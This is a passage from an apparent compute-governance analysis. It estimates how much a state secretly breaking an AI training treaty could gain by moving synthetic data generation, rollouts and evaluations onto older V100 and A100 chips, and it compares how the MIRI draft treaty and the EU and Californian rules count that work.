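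*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to a direct comparison between the V100 and the A100's generation. It presents inference software for the processors of China's Tianhe supercomputer. With a 7-billion-weight model, the software was 62% to 73% faster than two V100Ss (a V100 version with faster memory) and 67% to 84% faster than one A800, the A100's variant for the Chinese market. If the Tianhe setup was the same in both tests, two V100Ss were slightly faster than one A800, as expected from their memory bandwidth. The table rates a V100 at only 0.3 of an A100 because the A100 can also hold four times as many texts.

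FinePhrase suggests that rephrasing could take longer. If speed fell in proportion to the generator's size, an H100 that writes 9,200 tokens per second with SmolLM2 would write only about 2,000 with an 8-billion-weight model, and every time in the rephrasing column would be nearly three times as long. FinePhrase also used speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all at once. This requires spare arithmetic capacity, and a V100 has less of it than an H100 for each byte it reads. Even so, 10,000 V100s would finish the rephrasing job in about four days.

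Whether to split the model across chips depends on memory. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that spreading an 8-billion-weight model over eight current Nvidia chips raised its output by only 12% to 30%, so running a separate copy on each chip is far better. V100s are an exception for long texts, because a single chip has so little room for caches. Splitting each copy across two V100s would cut the long-solution job from 6.8 days to about 4.5, if the links between them added no delay.

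### A cheap job frees few modern chips

Old chips finish this work quickly largely because there isn't much of it. Generating a trillion rephrased tokens would take about 50,000 H100-hours, or around 20,000 GB300-hours if GB300s are faster in proportion to their memory bandwidth. Pretraining Beam took 3.0 million GB300-hours, so moving the rephrasing to old chips would save less than 1% of that. Moving 8 trillion tokens would save about 6%.

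Per active weight, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it. Writing becomes a smaller part of the total as the new model grows and the generator stays the same size. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports this pattern at a very small scale. Producing the synthetic data took 26.7% of the H100-hours for a model with 400 million weights and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

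The saving is larger when the generator is large or the pipeline discards much of its output. With as much computing per token as REWIRE used, generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 12% as much computing as Beam's pretraining. A trillion tokens of long solutions from the 8-billion-weight model would take about 4%, or 15% if only one in four survived checking. Real projects can use far more computing than these efficient pipelines. Olmo 3's developers used several times as many chip-hours on synthetic data as on their larger pretraining run, though on a different kind of chip.

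### Cleaning and filtering the data

Much of the work of preparing data doesn't need AI chips of any age. Reflection, for example, began with 245 billion web pages. Its software extracted the text of each page and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. The table shows what happened next to the English, mathematics, science and code documents.

| Stage | Hardware that suits it | Tokens left (trillions) |
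|---|---|---|
| Sorted by subject | Ordinary processors | 111.0 |
| Near-duplicates removed | Ordinary processors | 52.7 |
| Rule-based filters applied | Ordinary processors | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers applied | AI chips, or ordinary processors for the simplest classifiers | 9.7 |

To find near-duplicates, the software computes a short fingerprint of each document from its overlapping runs of tokens. It then compares only documents with similar fingerprints, counting how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Reflection ran this on CPU machines from many providers and designed it to keep running when a provider took back some of the machines. CPUs had removed more than four fifths of the tokens before the quality classifiers started.

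The classifiers rank the remaining documents. Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it on the rest. The large model therefore processed only a tiny sample, which a few modern chips could handle.

A classifier with a billion weights would take about 17 hours to read all 19.2 trillion tokens of English, science and code on 10,000 V100s running at half their peak speed, and about 7 hours on the same number of A100s. The job consists entirely of reading, for which a V100 is worth only 0.13 of an H100, so running it on V100s would free only 22,000 H100-hours. Many quality classifiers are much smaller and would take proportionally less time.

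Developers can even do without AI chips here, with some loss of quality. Reflection trained a second classifier on the same labels with fastText, a simple program that runs well on ordinary processors. For a random pair of one good and one bad document, the fastText version ranked the good one higher 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the main classifier. Two widely used public classifiers scored 60% and 66%, so good labels made more difference than a larger classifier.

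Some pipelines also compute *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Reflection used them to find training problems that paraphrased its test questions. Embedding models are usually small enough to run on a single V100, and they again only process input text, without generating any.

### Reading scanned pages

Many of Beam's training documents were PDFs, and converting them to text is a heavier job. The server's ordinary processors turn each page into an image, and a model on the AI chips transcribes it. The model processes the image as a long run of tokens and generates the text one token at a time, so the work combines prefill and decode in much the same way as rephrasing. An old chip's exchange rate should therefore be similar to its rate for rephrasing.

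In Reflection's pipeline, transcribing a page took about twice as long as producing its image, and roughly a hundred processes preparing images kept eight AI chips busy. A server with V100s would transcribe more slowly, so it would need fewer of these processes. Reflection's engineers also tuned the batch sizes separately for each type of chip, because a single setting would have wasted capacity on all of them. Anyone with V100s would have to repeat that tuning.

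The pipeline tolerates unreliable hardware. It sends each page as a separate request, retries a failed request up to three times, and drops a document only if more than two of its pages fail. The model also makes mistakes, and sometimes repeats the same phrase endlessly when a page is blank or faded. Reflection's detector for these loops caught 99.3% of the severe cases. A weaker model on old chips would probably need such checks even more.

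### Evaluations

Routine checks on saved versions of the model need new weights, but only once per version, and training continues while they run. Many use short questions, such as the twelve sets on which Niklaus and colleagues tested their models, with three solved examples before each question. In these tests the model processes far more text than it generates, so a V100's exchange rate is close to its low ratio of arithmetic speeds.

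The workload is modest, though. If a round of checks requires reading 100 million tokens, a hundred V100s running an 8-billion-weight model at half their peak speed would finish in about four minutes. A single copy of a model like Beam would need forty V100s and take at least half an hour, plus several minutes to receive the weights. That is fast enough for a check every few hours.

Agent tests take much longer because the model has to act, wait for results and act again. If one attempt requires 100,000 tokens in sequence, a fully loaded V100 writing 28 tokens per second for each user would need an hour, and an H100 would need 40 minutes. More attempts don't have to take longer, since they can all run at the same time on different chips. Developers can run such tests overnight.

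However, slow chips can lower scores on timed evaluations. A model given two hours for a test gets less done on V100s than on modern hardware. Limiting tokens or steps instead of time avoids this problem. Compressing a model into a smaller number format can also lower its score slightly. Comparisons between saved versions of a model remain fair if all of them run on the same chips in the same format.

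Old chips are unsuitable when someone needs the answer at once. If a main run on thousands of modern chips seems to be going wrong, waiting several hours for a test could waste more computing than the old chips save. Old chips are also too slow for people probing a model in live conversation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* reports response targets of under 10 milliseconds for an 8-billion-weight model, but a single V100 needs 17.8 milliseconds just to read the weights once. Splitting a model over more chips makes it faster. Erdil's estimates imply that a 70-billion-weight model could write those 100,000 tokens in 16 minutes on V100s, compared with 11 on H100s, but only with more than four times as many chips.

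Some models are also too large to evaluate on older chips. The developer of a model with ten trillion weights could still evaluate its smaller experimental models on old chips, but would have to test the final model on modern ones.

### Is the data only as good as its generator?

Fast generation on old chips is worth little if they can run only small models and those models write poor text. Niklaus and colleagues tested whether small models write poor text when rephrasing. They had five versions of Google's Gemma 3 turn the same web pages into mathematics problems, then trained new models, the "students", on an equal mixture of that text and ordinary web text. The scores below are averages over the twelve tests.

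| Size of student | Generator: 270 million weights | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weights | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 6.2 billion weights | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator was clearly worse, but above a billion weights, size made little difference. Repeating a run with different random numbers changed the score by up to about 0.5, more than most of the gaps between the larger generators. Size mattered more when a more complicated instruction asked the model to plan its rewrite first, with a 4-billion-weight generator scoring 14.58 and a 1-billion-weight one 13.72.

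Variety mattered more than correctness. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, while a Qwen 3 model of the same size always did, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same word. The paper attributes the weaker results from Qwen's text to this sameness.

These student models were tiny, and each trained on only 21 billion tokens. A frontier model trains on about a thousand times as many, and may already have learned everything a small model can extract from a web page. So the experiment gives good reason to use small generators for rephrasing, but it doesn't show whether their output would help the largest models.

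Another worry is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of human writing. The same experiments show a milder version. Students trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 when half the text came from the web. With synthetic mathematics problems, the difference was negligible, at 15.20 without web text and 15.31 with it. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic. A developer with plenty of web text can therefore avoid most of the damage by mixing it in.

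*It's All Training* (2026), led by the company Pleias, defends training models entirely on synthetic data. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Pleias used examples from a frontier model to fine-tune smaller models, including one with 12 billion weights, and the smaller models then wrote the dataset. A 600-million-weight model trained on SYNTH alone beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. It also came within 5 points of Qwen's model of similar size, which had trained on far more text.

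Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result with SYNTH, which scored 10.03 in their tests. That was lower than all but one of the eight datasets they compared and well below the best collection of web text, which scored 13.77. The choice of tests probably explains part of the gap. Pleias concedes that its models lag on questions that draw on broad knowledge of the web, which 58,698 articles can't supply. Pleias's success with SYNTH is better evidence that small generators can produce training data for a chosen body of knowledge than that they can replace web text.

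A student model can learn factual knowledge well from generated text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model invent ways to study each of 6 million Wikipedia articles and then apply them in writing, which produced a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-weight model trained on this text, mixed with ordinary pretraining data, answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The facts were already in Wikipedia, so the generator only had to restate them in enough different ways.

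The objection is much stronger for solved problems and agent sessions, where the generator has to find the answer itself, because checking can only remove wrong solutions. If a model solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts and all attempts are equally long, it must write 50 trillion tokens to produce a trillion tokens of correct solutions. At the speeds in the earlier table, that would take 10,000 V100s 340 days and 10,000 A100s about 94 days. An 8-billion-weight model wouldn't be able to solve many of the most valuable problems at all.

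Old chips can also run larger generators. A 70-billion-weight model fits on one server of eight V100s, with over 100 GB left for caches. At the V100's exchange rate of roughly 0.16 to 0.25, 10,000 V100s could generate REWIRE's 400 billion tokens again in six to nine days, and A100s could do it in under three. A server of eight A100s could also hold a compressed copy of Beam. Reflection used many open models to write, solve and check its mid-training data, partly so that no single model's habits would dominate. A developer with old chips could do the same. The strictest limit is on problems that only the newest and largest models can solve, because a developer would have to run such a model on modern chips or get its answers from someone who does.

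## How much would a cheating state gain?

Older chips can take over much of the supporting work, at least for models small enough to fit on them. A cheating state gains from this only by using the time it frees on its modern chips. The size of the gain depends mainly on how large the older fleet is relative to the modern one and on how much of the modern chips' time was spent on supporting work.

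### The arithmetic of freed chips

Suppose the state can use M modern chips for forbidden training, and these chips spend a share s of their time on supporting work that could move elsewhere. The state also has L older chips, each with an exchange rate of e, so together they can do the supporting work of eL modern chips.

The simplest case is a fixed amount of supporting work. The state might need one dataset and one set of evaluations, for instance, however large it makes the main run. At the start, sM modern chips are doing supporting work and (1 − s)M are doing everything else. The older chips can relieve eL of the modern ones, but never more than sM, because only that many were doing work that can move. The capacity for everything else therefore grows by this fraction:

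min(sM, eL) ÷ ((1 − s)M)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Once the older chips do all the supporting work, the modern chips can spend all their time on the remaining work instead of a share 1 − s, so capacity for that work rises to 1/(1 − s) times the original. Adding more older chips would not raise it further. This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law, which describes how far extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run on one.

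In reinforcement learning, supporting work usually grows with the rest, since a trainer that makes twice as many updates needs about twice as many rollouts. Two limits then apply. The two fleets together can do no more work than M + eL modern chips. The modern chips must also do everything that can't move, which uses up all their time once total output reaches M/(1 − s). Relative to the modern chips alone, output rises to the smaller of

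1 + eL/M  and  1/(1 − s)

A project of fixed size would speed up by the same factor, because finishing it in half the time means doing both kinds of work twice as fast.

Suppose a hypothetical state has 10,000 H100s and 50,000 V100s. These numbers are not an estimate of what any country has. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can't reliably find data centers smaller than about the size of this H100 fleet. Each V100 does between 0.126 times the work of an H100, when arithmetic is the limit, and 0.27 times, when memory bandwidth is the limit. The V100s can therefore do the supporting work of 6,300 to 13,500 H100s.

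| Movable share (s) | Exchange rate (e) | Capacity for the rest, if supporting work is fixed | Total output, if both grow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 2.0 times | 1.63 times |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 4.15 times | 1.63 times |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 5.0 times | 2.35 times |

The large numbers in the third column show the increase in chips for the main run and other work that can't move, not in the productivity of the whole project. With s at 0.8, only 2,000 H100s were doing that work, so adding 6,300 freed chips gives 8,300, or 4.15 times as many. The last column is the better guide for a project dominated by reinforcement learning.

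In that column, the V100s raise output to between 1.6 and 2.35 times the original when s is 0.8. When s is 0.5, output cannot more than double. At the higher exchange rate, 37,000 V100s would be enough to reach that limit, and the other 13,000 would have no supporting work to do.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that pace, a gain of 1.63 times equals about four months of growth, and a gain of 2.35 times equals about seven.

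### Which assumption matters most?

Each row of the next table changes one assumption from a middle case, which has an exchange rate of 0.2, a movable share of 0.8 and both kinds of work growing together. Output in the middle case is exactly double what the H100s could produce alone.

| Assumption changed | New value | Output relative to the modern chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 0.126 to 0.27 | 1.63 to 2.35 |
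| Movable share | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.43 to 2.0 |
| Older chips | 50,000 A100s instead of V100s | 2.6 to 4.05 |
| Modern chips | 10,000 Rubin chips instead of H100s | 1.16 to 1.24 |
| Number of H100s | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Number of H100s | 1,000 | 5.0 |

The gain depends most on the size and age of the modern fleet. The V100s would double the output of 10,000 H100s, but they would add only 10% to the output of 100,000 H100s and not much more than that to the output of 10,000 Rubin chips. A state with 1,000 H100s would get a fivefold gain, but that would bring it only to the output of 5,000 H100s, and it would need just 20,000 of its V100s to get there. The V100s would add the equivalent of 4,000 H100s to this small fleet and 10,000 to either of the larger H100 fleets.

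The movable share sets the ceiling, so it matters only once the state has enough older chips to reach that ceiling. A share of 0.8 is probably optimistic. Suppose final runs take a tenth of a developer's chip time, as they did at OpenAI, and rollouts take 40% to 60% of that tenth. If the rollouts can move, along with between a quarter and three quarters of the work outside final runs, the share is between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the ceiling is between 1.4 and 3.8.

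The share can also change a lot within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for models of 8 billion and 30 billion weights. Generation took 37% and 23% of the time in the first stage, but 81% and 87% in the second, when the models reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens. An analyst estimating s should therefore begin with the kind of task the model is learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists the model's size and how much work the scoring takes as things to check.

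Two complications reduce the gain. The first is that the stages have to happen in order. In Beam's budget, at peak capacity, pretraining and mid-training took 31% of the chip time and reinforcement learning took 69%. H100s should give similar proportions, because the GB300s that Reflection used are faster than H100s by nearly the same factor in arithmetic and in bandwidth. Suppose a project with these proportions takes 100 days on the modern chips alone. The V100s can't start generating rollouts until pretraining and mid-training are finished, so they don't shorten the first 31 days. The other 69 days shrink to between 29 and 42. The project then takes 60 to 73 days, a speed-up of 1.36 to 1.66 instead of the 1.63 to 2.29 that the formula gives for the same movable share. A state developing several models could recover some of the loss by overlapping them, with the V100s generating rollouts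 for one model while the H100s pretrain the next.

Extra chips also help less and less when training waits for the longest rollouts. In Gao and colleagues' ROSE experiments, three quarters of the rollouts finished in the first 30% of the batch's total time. Giving an 8-billion-weight model more chips shortened the average rollout stage only from 607 to 435 seconds. Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting, but a constant exchange rate still overstates what 50,000 slow chips could do.

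### What the division of labor adds

The state could also use its V100s in the main run. Their exchange rate would be at most the ratio of arithmetic speeds, 0.126, so 50,000 of them would contribute at most as much as 6,300 H100s. That would multiply total capacity by 1.63, the same as the lower exchange rate did for supporting work, but only if the slow links between servers caused no delay. If the links and the V100's small memory wasted half of its speed, the figure would fall to about 1.3. For a large model, the V100s might contribute nothing because the H100s would have to wait for them.

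Economists call the reason for dividing the work *comparative advantage*. A country that makes everything less efficiently than its neighbor can still gain from trade by specializing in the goods where its disadvantage is smallest. The V100 is worse than the H100 at every job, but its disadvantage is smaller at decode than at training. A thousand V100s could do the training work of at most 126 H100s, but using them for decode could free as many as 270 H100s for training.

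For the whole fleet, the division of labor itself can add at most 7,200 H100s (13,500 minus 6,300) to a best-case training run. At the more realistic rate of 0.17 to 0.25 for long rollouts on an 8-billion-weight model, it adds between 2,200 and 6,200. If training on V100s would waste half their speed, the gain from using them for rollouts instead rises to between 5,350 and 9,350 H100s.

Document scoring doesn't offer this advantage because it is limited by arithmetic. Moving it to V100s still makes sense, but only because the chips can work independently and so avoid the slow links.

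A verifier who counted older chips in H100-equivalents would underestimate their usefulness for decode by about half.

### Modern chips that already run inference

A state may not need V100s if it can do the supporting work on its modern chips while claiming a lawful purpose. An agreement that bans large training runs would probably still let states run AI services, which use the kind of computing that supporting work needs.

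Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of them. The rest presumably served smaller developers, open-weight models and other applications, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media. A state with 1% of the 16 million would have 160,000 H100-equivalents. The 50,000 V100s could do as much supporting work as 4% to 8% of that state's chips.

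Even if inspectors restricted the connections between these modern chips, the chips would still be suited to inference, which is also the best use of the V100s. A restricted H100 is better at it, since it replaces four to eight V100s, holds larger models and runs current software. The ROSE system already generates rollouts on borrowed chips that otherwise serve customers.

Suppose the state could divert the time of 10,000 lawful H100s to rollouts, in addition to the 10,000 it uses for forbidden training. If half of the work can move to other chips, the diverted H100s alone raise output to its ceiling of twice the original, and the V100s add nothing. If four fifths can move, the diverted H100s double output and the V100s raise it further, to between 2.6 and 3.35 times the original. The V100s are therefore redundant only when other chips already do all the movable work.

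How much a cheating state would gain from uncounted older chips depends largely on whether inspectors can tell permitted inference from rollouts for a forbidden model. If they can, the older chips may be the state's only spare capacity for those rollouts. Otherwise, the state could run them on the modern chips inspectors already know about, which would be a larger problem than the older chips.

### Published models and datasets

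A state could build on published work. Companies and research groups release the weights of capable models, and some also release training data and software. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes a model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, that they trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. They released the model and the full infrastructure they used. Adopting such software would save a state engineering time, but its chips would still have to generate just as many rollouts.

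Starting from someone else's base model saves much more computing. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. In the 100-day project with Beam's proportions, a suitable published base model would remove the 31 days of pretraining and mid-training. That leaves 69 days, within the 60 to 73 days achieved with the V100s and no published model.

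With both a published model and the V100s, the project would take between 29 and 42 days. The two savings add up because the published model replaces the main run, which older chips can't do, and most of the remaining work is rollouts that older chips can handle. The maximum speed-up from older chips also rises from 2.3 to 5.5, because the trainer used only 18% of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning.

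*CantoneseLLM v2* shows a similar balance in a small project built on existing models. The main stage of reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference optimization combined. Based on the share of time spent on generation, rollouts made up roughly 70% of the successful work.

A small project like this hardly needs modern chips. If each of those 2,472 GPU-hours took ten hours on a V100, a thousand V100s would finish in about a day. A model of 8 billion weights can train on a single server of eight V100s. Published models therefore let a state with only older chips do some post-training on its own, but far below frontier scale.

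Starting from a published model only brings a state up to the level of the best published work, and the state must make any further progress itself. If the agreement also stopped the release of new models, the available starting points would gradually fall behind what a state could train for itself. V100s also can't run the largest open models at a useful speed, so a state may have to choose between a better base model and one that its old chips can help to train.

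Published datasets save fairly little chip time. With 10,000 H100s, a state could regenerate the text in REWIRE in a day and a half and the text in FinePhrase in an hour and a half. Published recipes save more, because anyone who reads the FinePhrase paper can skip most of the experiments behind it.

### Answers from rivals' models

Old chips are least useful for problems that only the largest models can solve. A developer can instead get those solutions by *distillation*, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model often belongs to a competitor that sells access to it.

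Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, which Denain and Wu cite, mainly targeted programming and tool use. Later campaigns were larger, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba alone.

The next table compares this with what older chips could generate, which requires a length for each exchange. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the early campaigns of MiniMax and Moonshot together. The table's last column shows how long 10,000 V100s would take to generate the same number of tokens with an 8-billion-weight model, at the speed estimated earlier for long solutions.

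| Company | Period | Exchanges (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Time for 10,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | over 13 | 130–325 | 1–2 days |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 | 1,500–3,800 | 10–26 days |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 | 230–575 | 2–4 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 | 120–300 | 1–2 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 | 34–85 | under a day |

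The token counts are rough. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), gives only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", so the true totals may be lower.

Even at the high end, old chips could generate the same volume of data within weeks, but an 8-billion-weight model running on them couldn't solve the problems for which these companies turned to Claude. Getting training data from a rival's model therefore replaces the work that V100s do worst, but relatively little of the work they do well.

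Rivals' models can also do other supporting tasks. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to filter training data, write tasks and judge the output of other models. A rival's model is a direct substitute for older chips in these jobs, and probably does them better.

A competitor's answers cannot substitute for rollouts in the same way. Interconnects points out that a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A developer can use a competitor's answers to prepare the model beforehand, which may shorten the reinforcement learning, but it still needs its own chips to generate the attempts. Older chips are useful for this even to a state that can buy all the answers it wants.

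Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. The American agencies describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and credit it with much shorter development times. Interconnects, responding to Anthropic's first disclosure before the larger figures came out, considered the disclosed amount enough to improve post-training meaningfully, but not crucial. For comparison, it put Olmo 3's fine-tuning data at about 20 billion tokens and said a tenfold increase would be reasonable. Microsoft AI (2026) shows that a developer can do without distillation, at least if it has enough computing. The company trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active, from scratch without distilling other companies' models.

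A cheating state could not rely on this source. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data collected by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range for reasoning tokens. Both figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own defenses, which developers may find ways around. Even after a 90% cut, Alibaba's campaign would be larger than MiniMax's earlier one. In its own experiments, Anthropic got substantial improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

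Secrecy is a more serious problem for a state breaking an agreement, because every request goes to a foreign company that may record it. Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Using V100s in the state's own data center would not alert a rival in this way, although 50,000 of them would draw up to 15 megawatts, about twice as much as the 10,000 H100s.

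### Decisive, helpful or redundant?

Older chips could decide whether a state succeeds if it has a small modern fleet, a published base model and a task that needs long rollouts. Suppose it has 2,000 H100s outside the inspectors' reach and plans reinforcement learning that would keep them busy for a year, with the same split between rollouts and the trainer as Beam. With 50,000 V100s as well, it could finish in 67 to 88 days, which might let it complete the model before being caught. The model would have to be small enough for V100s to run, so this is a threat only if a model of perhaps 8 to 32 billion weights would be dangerous. A100s would allow larger models, since a compressed copy of a model like Beam fits on one A100 server.

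A state with 10,000 H100s could carry out the project without the V100s, but adding them would shorten it by about a third in the example with Beam's proportions. A state that cares more about secrecy than speed might prefer to leave them out and take longer, because operating six times as many chips means more equipment and more people who know about the project.

A state with 100,000 modern chips available for forbidden training would gain little from 50,000 V100s, which would add between 6% and 14% to its output. The same is true of a state that can freely divert lawful inference chips. In both cases, the modern chips are the problem for inspectors, and removing every V100 would hardly slow the project.

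Older chips also lose most of their value when the state has very few modern chips. With only 100 H100s and a movable share of 0.8, the state could reach the output of 500 H100s by giving the supporting work to about 2,000 V100s. The remaining 48,000 V100s could contribute only by training as well, which would limit them to small models and experiments. If the state had no modern chips to free for training, the V100s would add only what they could train by themselves.

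## Do proposed rules count this work and these chips?

Whether supporting work on older chips would break an agreement depends on how the agreement defines training and AI chips. Most proposals limit either the FLOP used to train a model or the computing power a state may run without inspection. Such rules clearly cover the main training run on new chips, but it is less certain whether they cover rollouts, synthetic data and nine-year-old V100s.

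### What a draft treaty counts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft of such an agreement. They work at MIRI, where Scher also wrote the earlier study of verification with Thiergart. Their draft has three thresholds for a training run:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² FLOP | The developer must report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
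| More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Post-training here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. States can't stop people from running those models, but they can ban large modifications. Older chips help a state most when it applies reinforcement learning to a published model, so the post-training threshold is the most relevant one for these chips.

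Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's weights, and their examples include reinforcement learning and self-play. The definition leaves open whether the FLOP spent on generating rollouts count. On a broad reading they do, because reinforcement learning needs attempts to learn from. The mention of self-play supports this reading, since the games a model plays against itself are its rollouts. On a narrow reading they don't, because only the trainer's calculations optimize the weights. The broad reading seems more natural for these methods, but two rival states would want the definition to be explicit.

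Generating synthetic data fits the definition less well, because the generator's weights don't change and it may finish months before the training run starts. Inspectors would still see the data, because a developer must hand over all its training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. The developer may also use only approved techniques, and the approved list could cover data generation, since Scher and colleagues list it among the methods used to create frontier models. The draft therefore gives inspectors some control over synthetic data in declared runs, but it doesn't clearly count the computing that produced the data.

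Evaluations update no weights, so they aren't training runs. Experiments often are, but each is a separate run with its own FLOP total. The experiments that suit V100s, on models of up to about a billion active weights, take at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP each and would need no approval. An experiment on a model with 6 billion active weights would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and would need approval. The definition also covers large-scale searches over training settings, so inspectors might treat some groups of small experiments as a single run. For other small experiments, the draft relies on a separate ban on research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

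### What European and American law counts

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers instead of banning large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The rules on such models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

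The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the FLOP, using both of the readings that the MIRI draft leaves open. For an ordinary model, developers count only the computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. To find out whether a model poses a systemic risk, they count all computing that contributes to its capabilities.

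Under the second rule, the computing used to generate synthetic data counts, including for samples the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100, because finding those 10 required generating the rest. This also removes the practical objection that developers can't easily work out how much computing went into the part of a dataset they finally used, since they don't have to separate it from the rest.

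The Commission doesn't name rollouts, but they almost certainly count, because they are in effect synthetic data that few developers publish. By the same logic, discarded rollouts count too.

The exceptions cover much of the work that older chips could do. Evaluations don't count, because they measure a model's abilities without improving them. Experiments also don't count if they contribute only through what people learn from them, and this includes failed attempts to generate synthetic data. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, most research spending went to work outside the final training runs, so a large part of a developer's computing may not be counted. Developers can also leave out the training of reward models and of any stronger model whose answers the new model learns from.

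California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That wording probably covers rollouts, though the definition doesn't mention them or synthetic data.

The table compares the two more detailed texts. The entries marked "probably" are interpretations.

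| Work | MIRI draft | European guidelines, for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Probably counted | Probably counted |
| Private synthetic data | Unclear | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Published synthetic data | Unclear | Not counted |
| Scoring documents for quality | Unclear | Probably counted |
| Evaluations | Probably not counted | Not counted |
| Exploratory training runs | Each counted separately | Not counted |
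| Running a reward or judge model | Unclear | Probably counted, though training one is not |

A treaty could borrow the European rule on synthetic data, but it would need to reconsider the exception for published data. The Commission made that exception because developers may be unable to tell published synthetic data from other public text. Under a treaty between rival states, the same exception would let a dataset generated on uncounted chips stop counting as soon as someone published it.

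### How much difference the counting makes

Take a model with Beam's 23.4 billion active weights and the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active weight:

2 × 23.4 billion ≈ 47 billion FLOP per token

10²³ ÷ 47 billion ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

If generation counts toward the limit, the developer reaches it after about 2.1 trillion tokens, or 200 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, before counting any compute used by the trainer. Reading a new input token takes as much compute as generating one, so with equal amounts of input and output the developer reaches the limit after about 1.1 trillion generated tokens.

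A real run also needs a trainer, which uses about six FLOP per active weight for each token it trains on. The next table ignores input and shows how many tokens the trainer could use before the run reached 10²³ FLOP.

| What counts | FLOP per active weight, per token learned from | Tokens within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer only | 6 | 710 billion |
| Trainer and rollouts, with every rollout used | 8 | 530 billion |
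| Trainer and rollouts, with one in ten used | 26 | 160 billion |

If the trainer uses every rollout, counting rollouts toward the limit cuts the permitted training by a quarter, because they make up a quarter of the FLOP even in a project where they take most of the chip time. The cut is much larger when the developer generates many attempts and keeps a few. If one rollout in ten is used, it is more than three quarters.

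The rule could also determine how long a fleet of older chips can be used within the limit. A model with 8 billion weights can generate about 6.3 trillion tokens with 10²³ FLOP. At the speed estimated earlier for long solutions, 50,000 V100s would generate that many in eight or nine days. They could continue indefinitely if generation doesn't count toward the limit.

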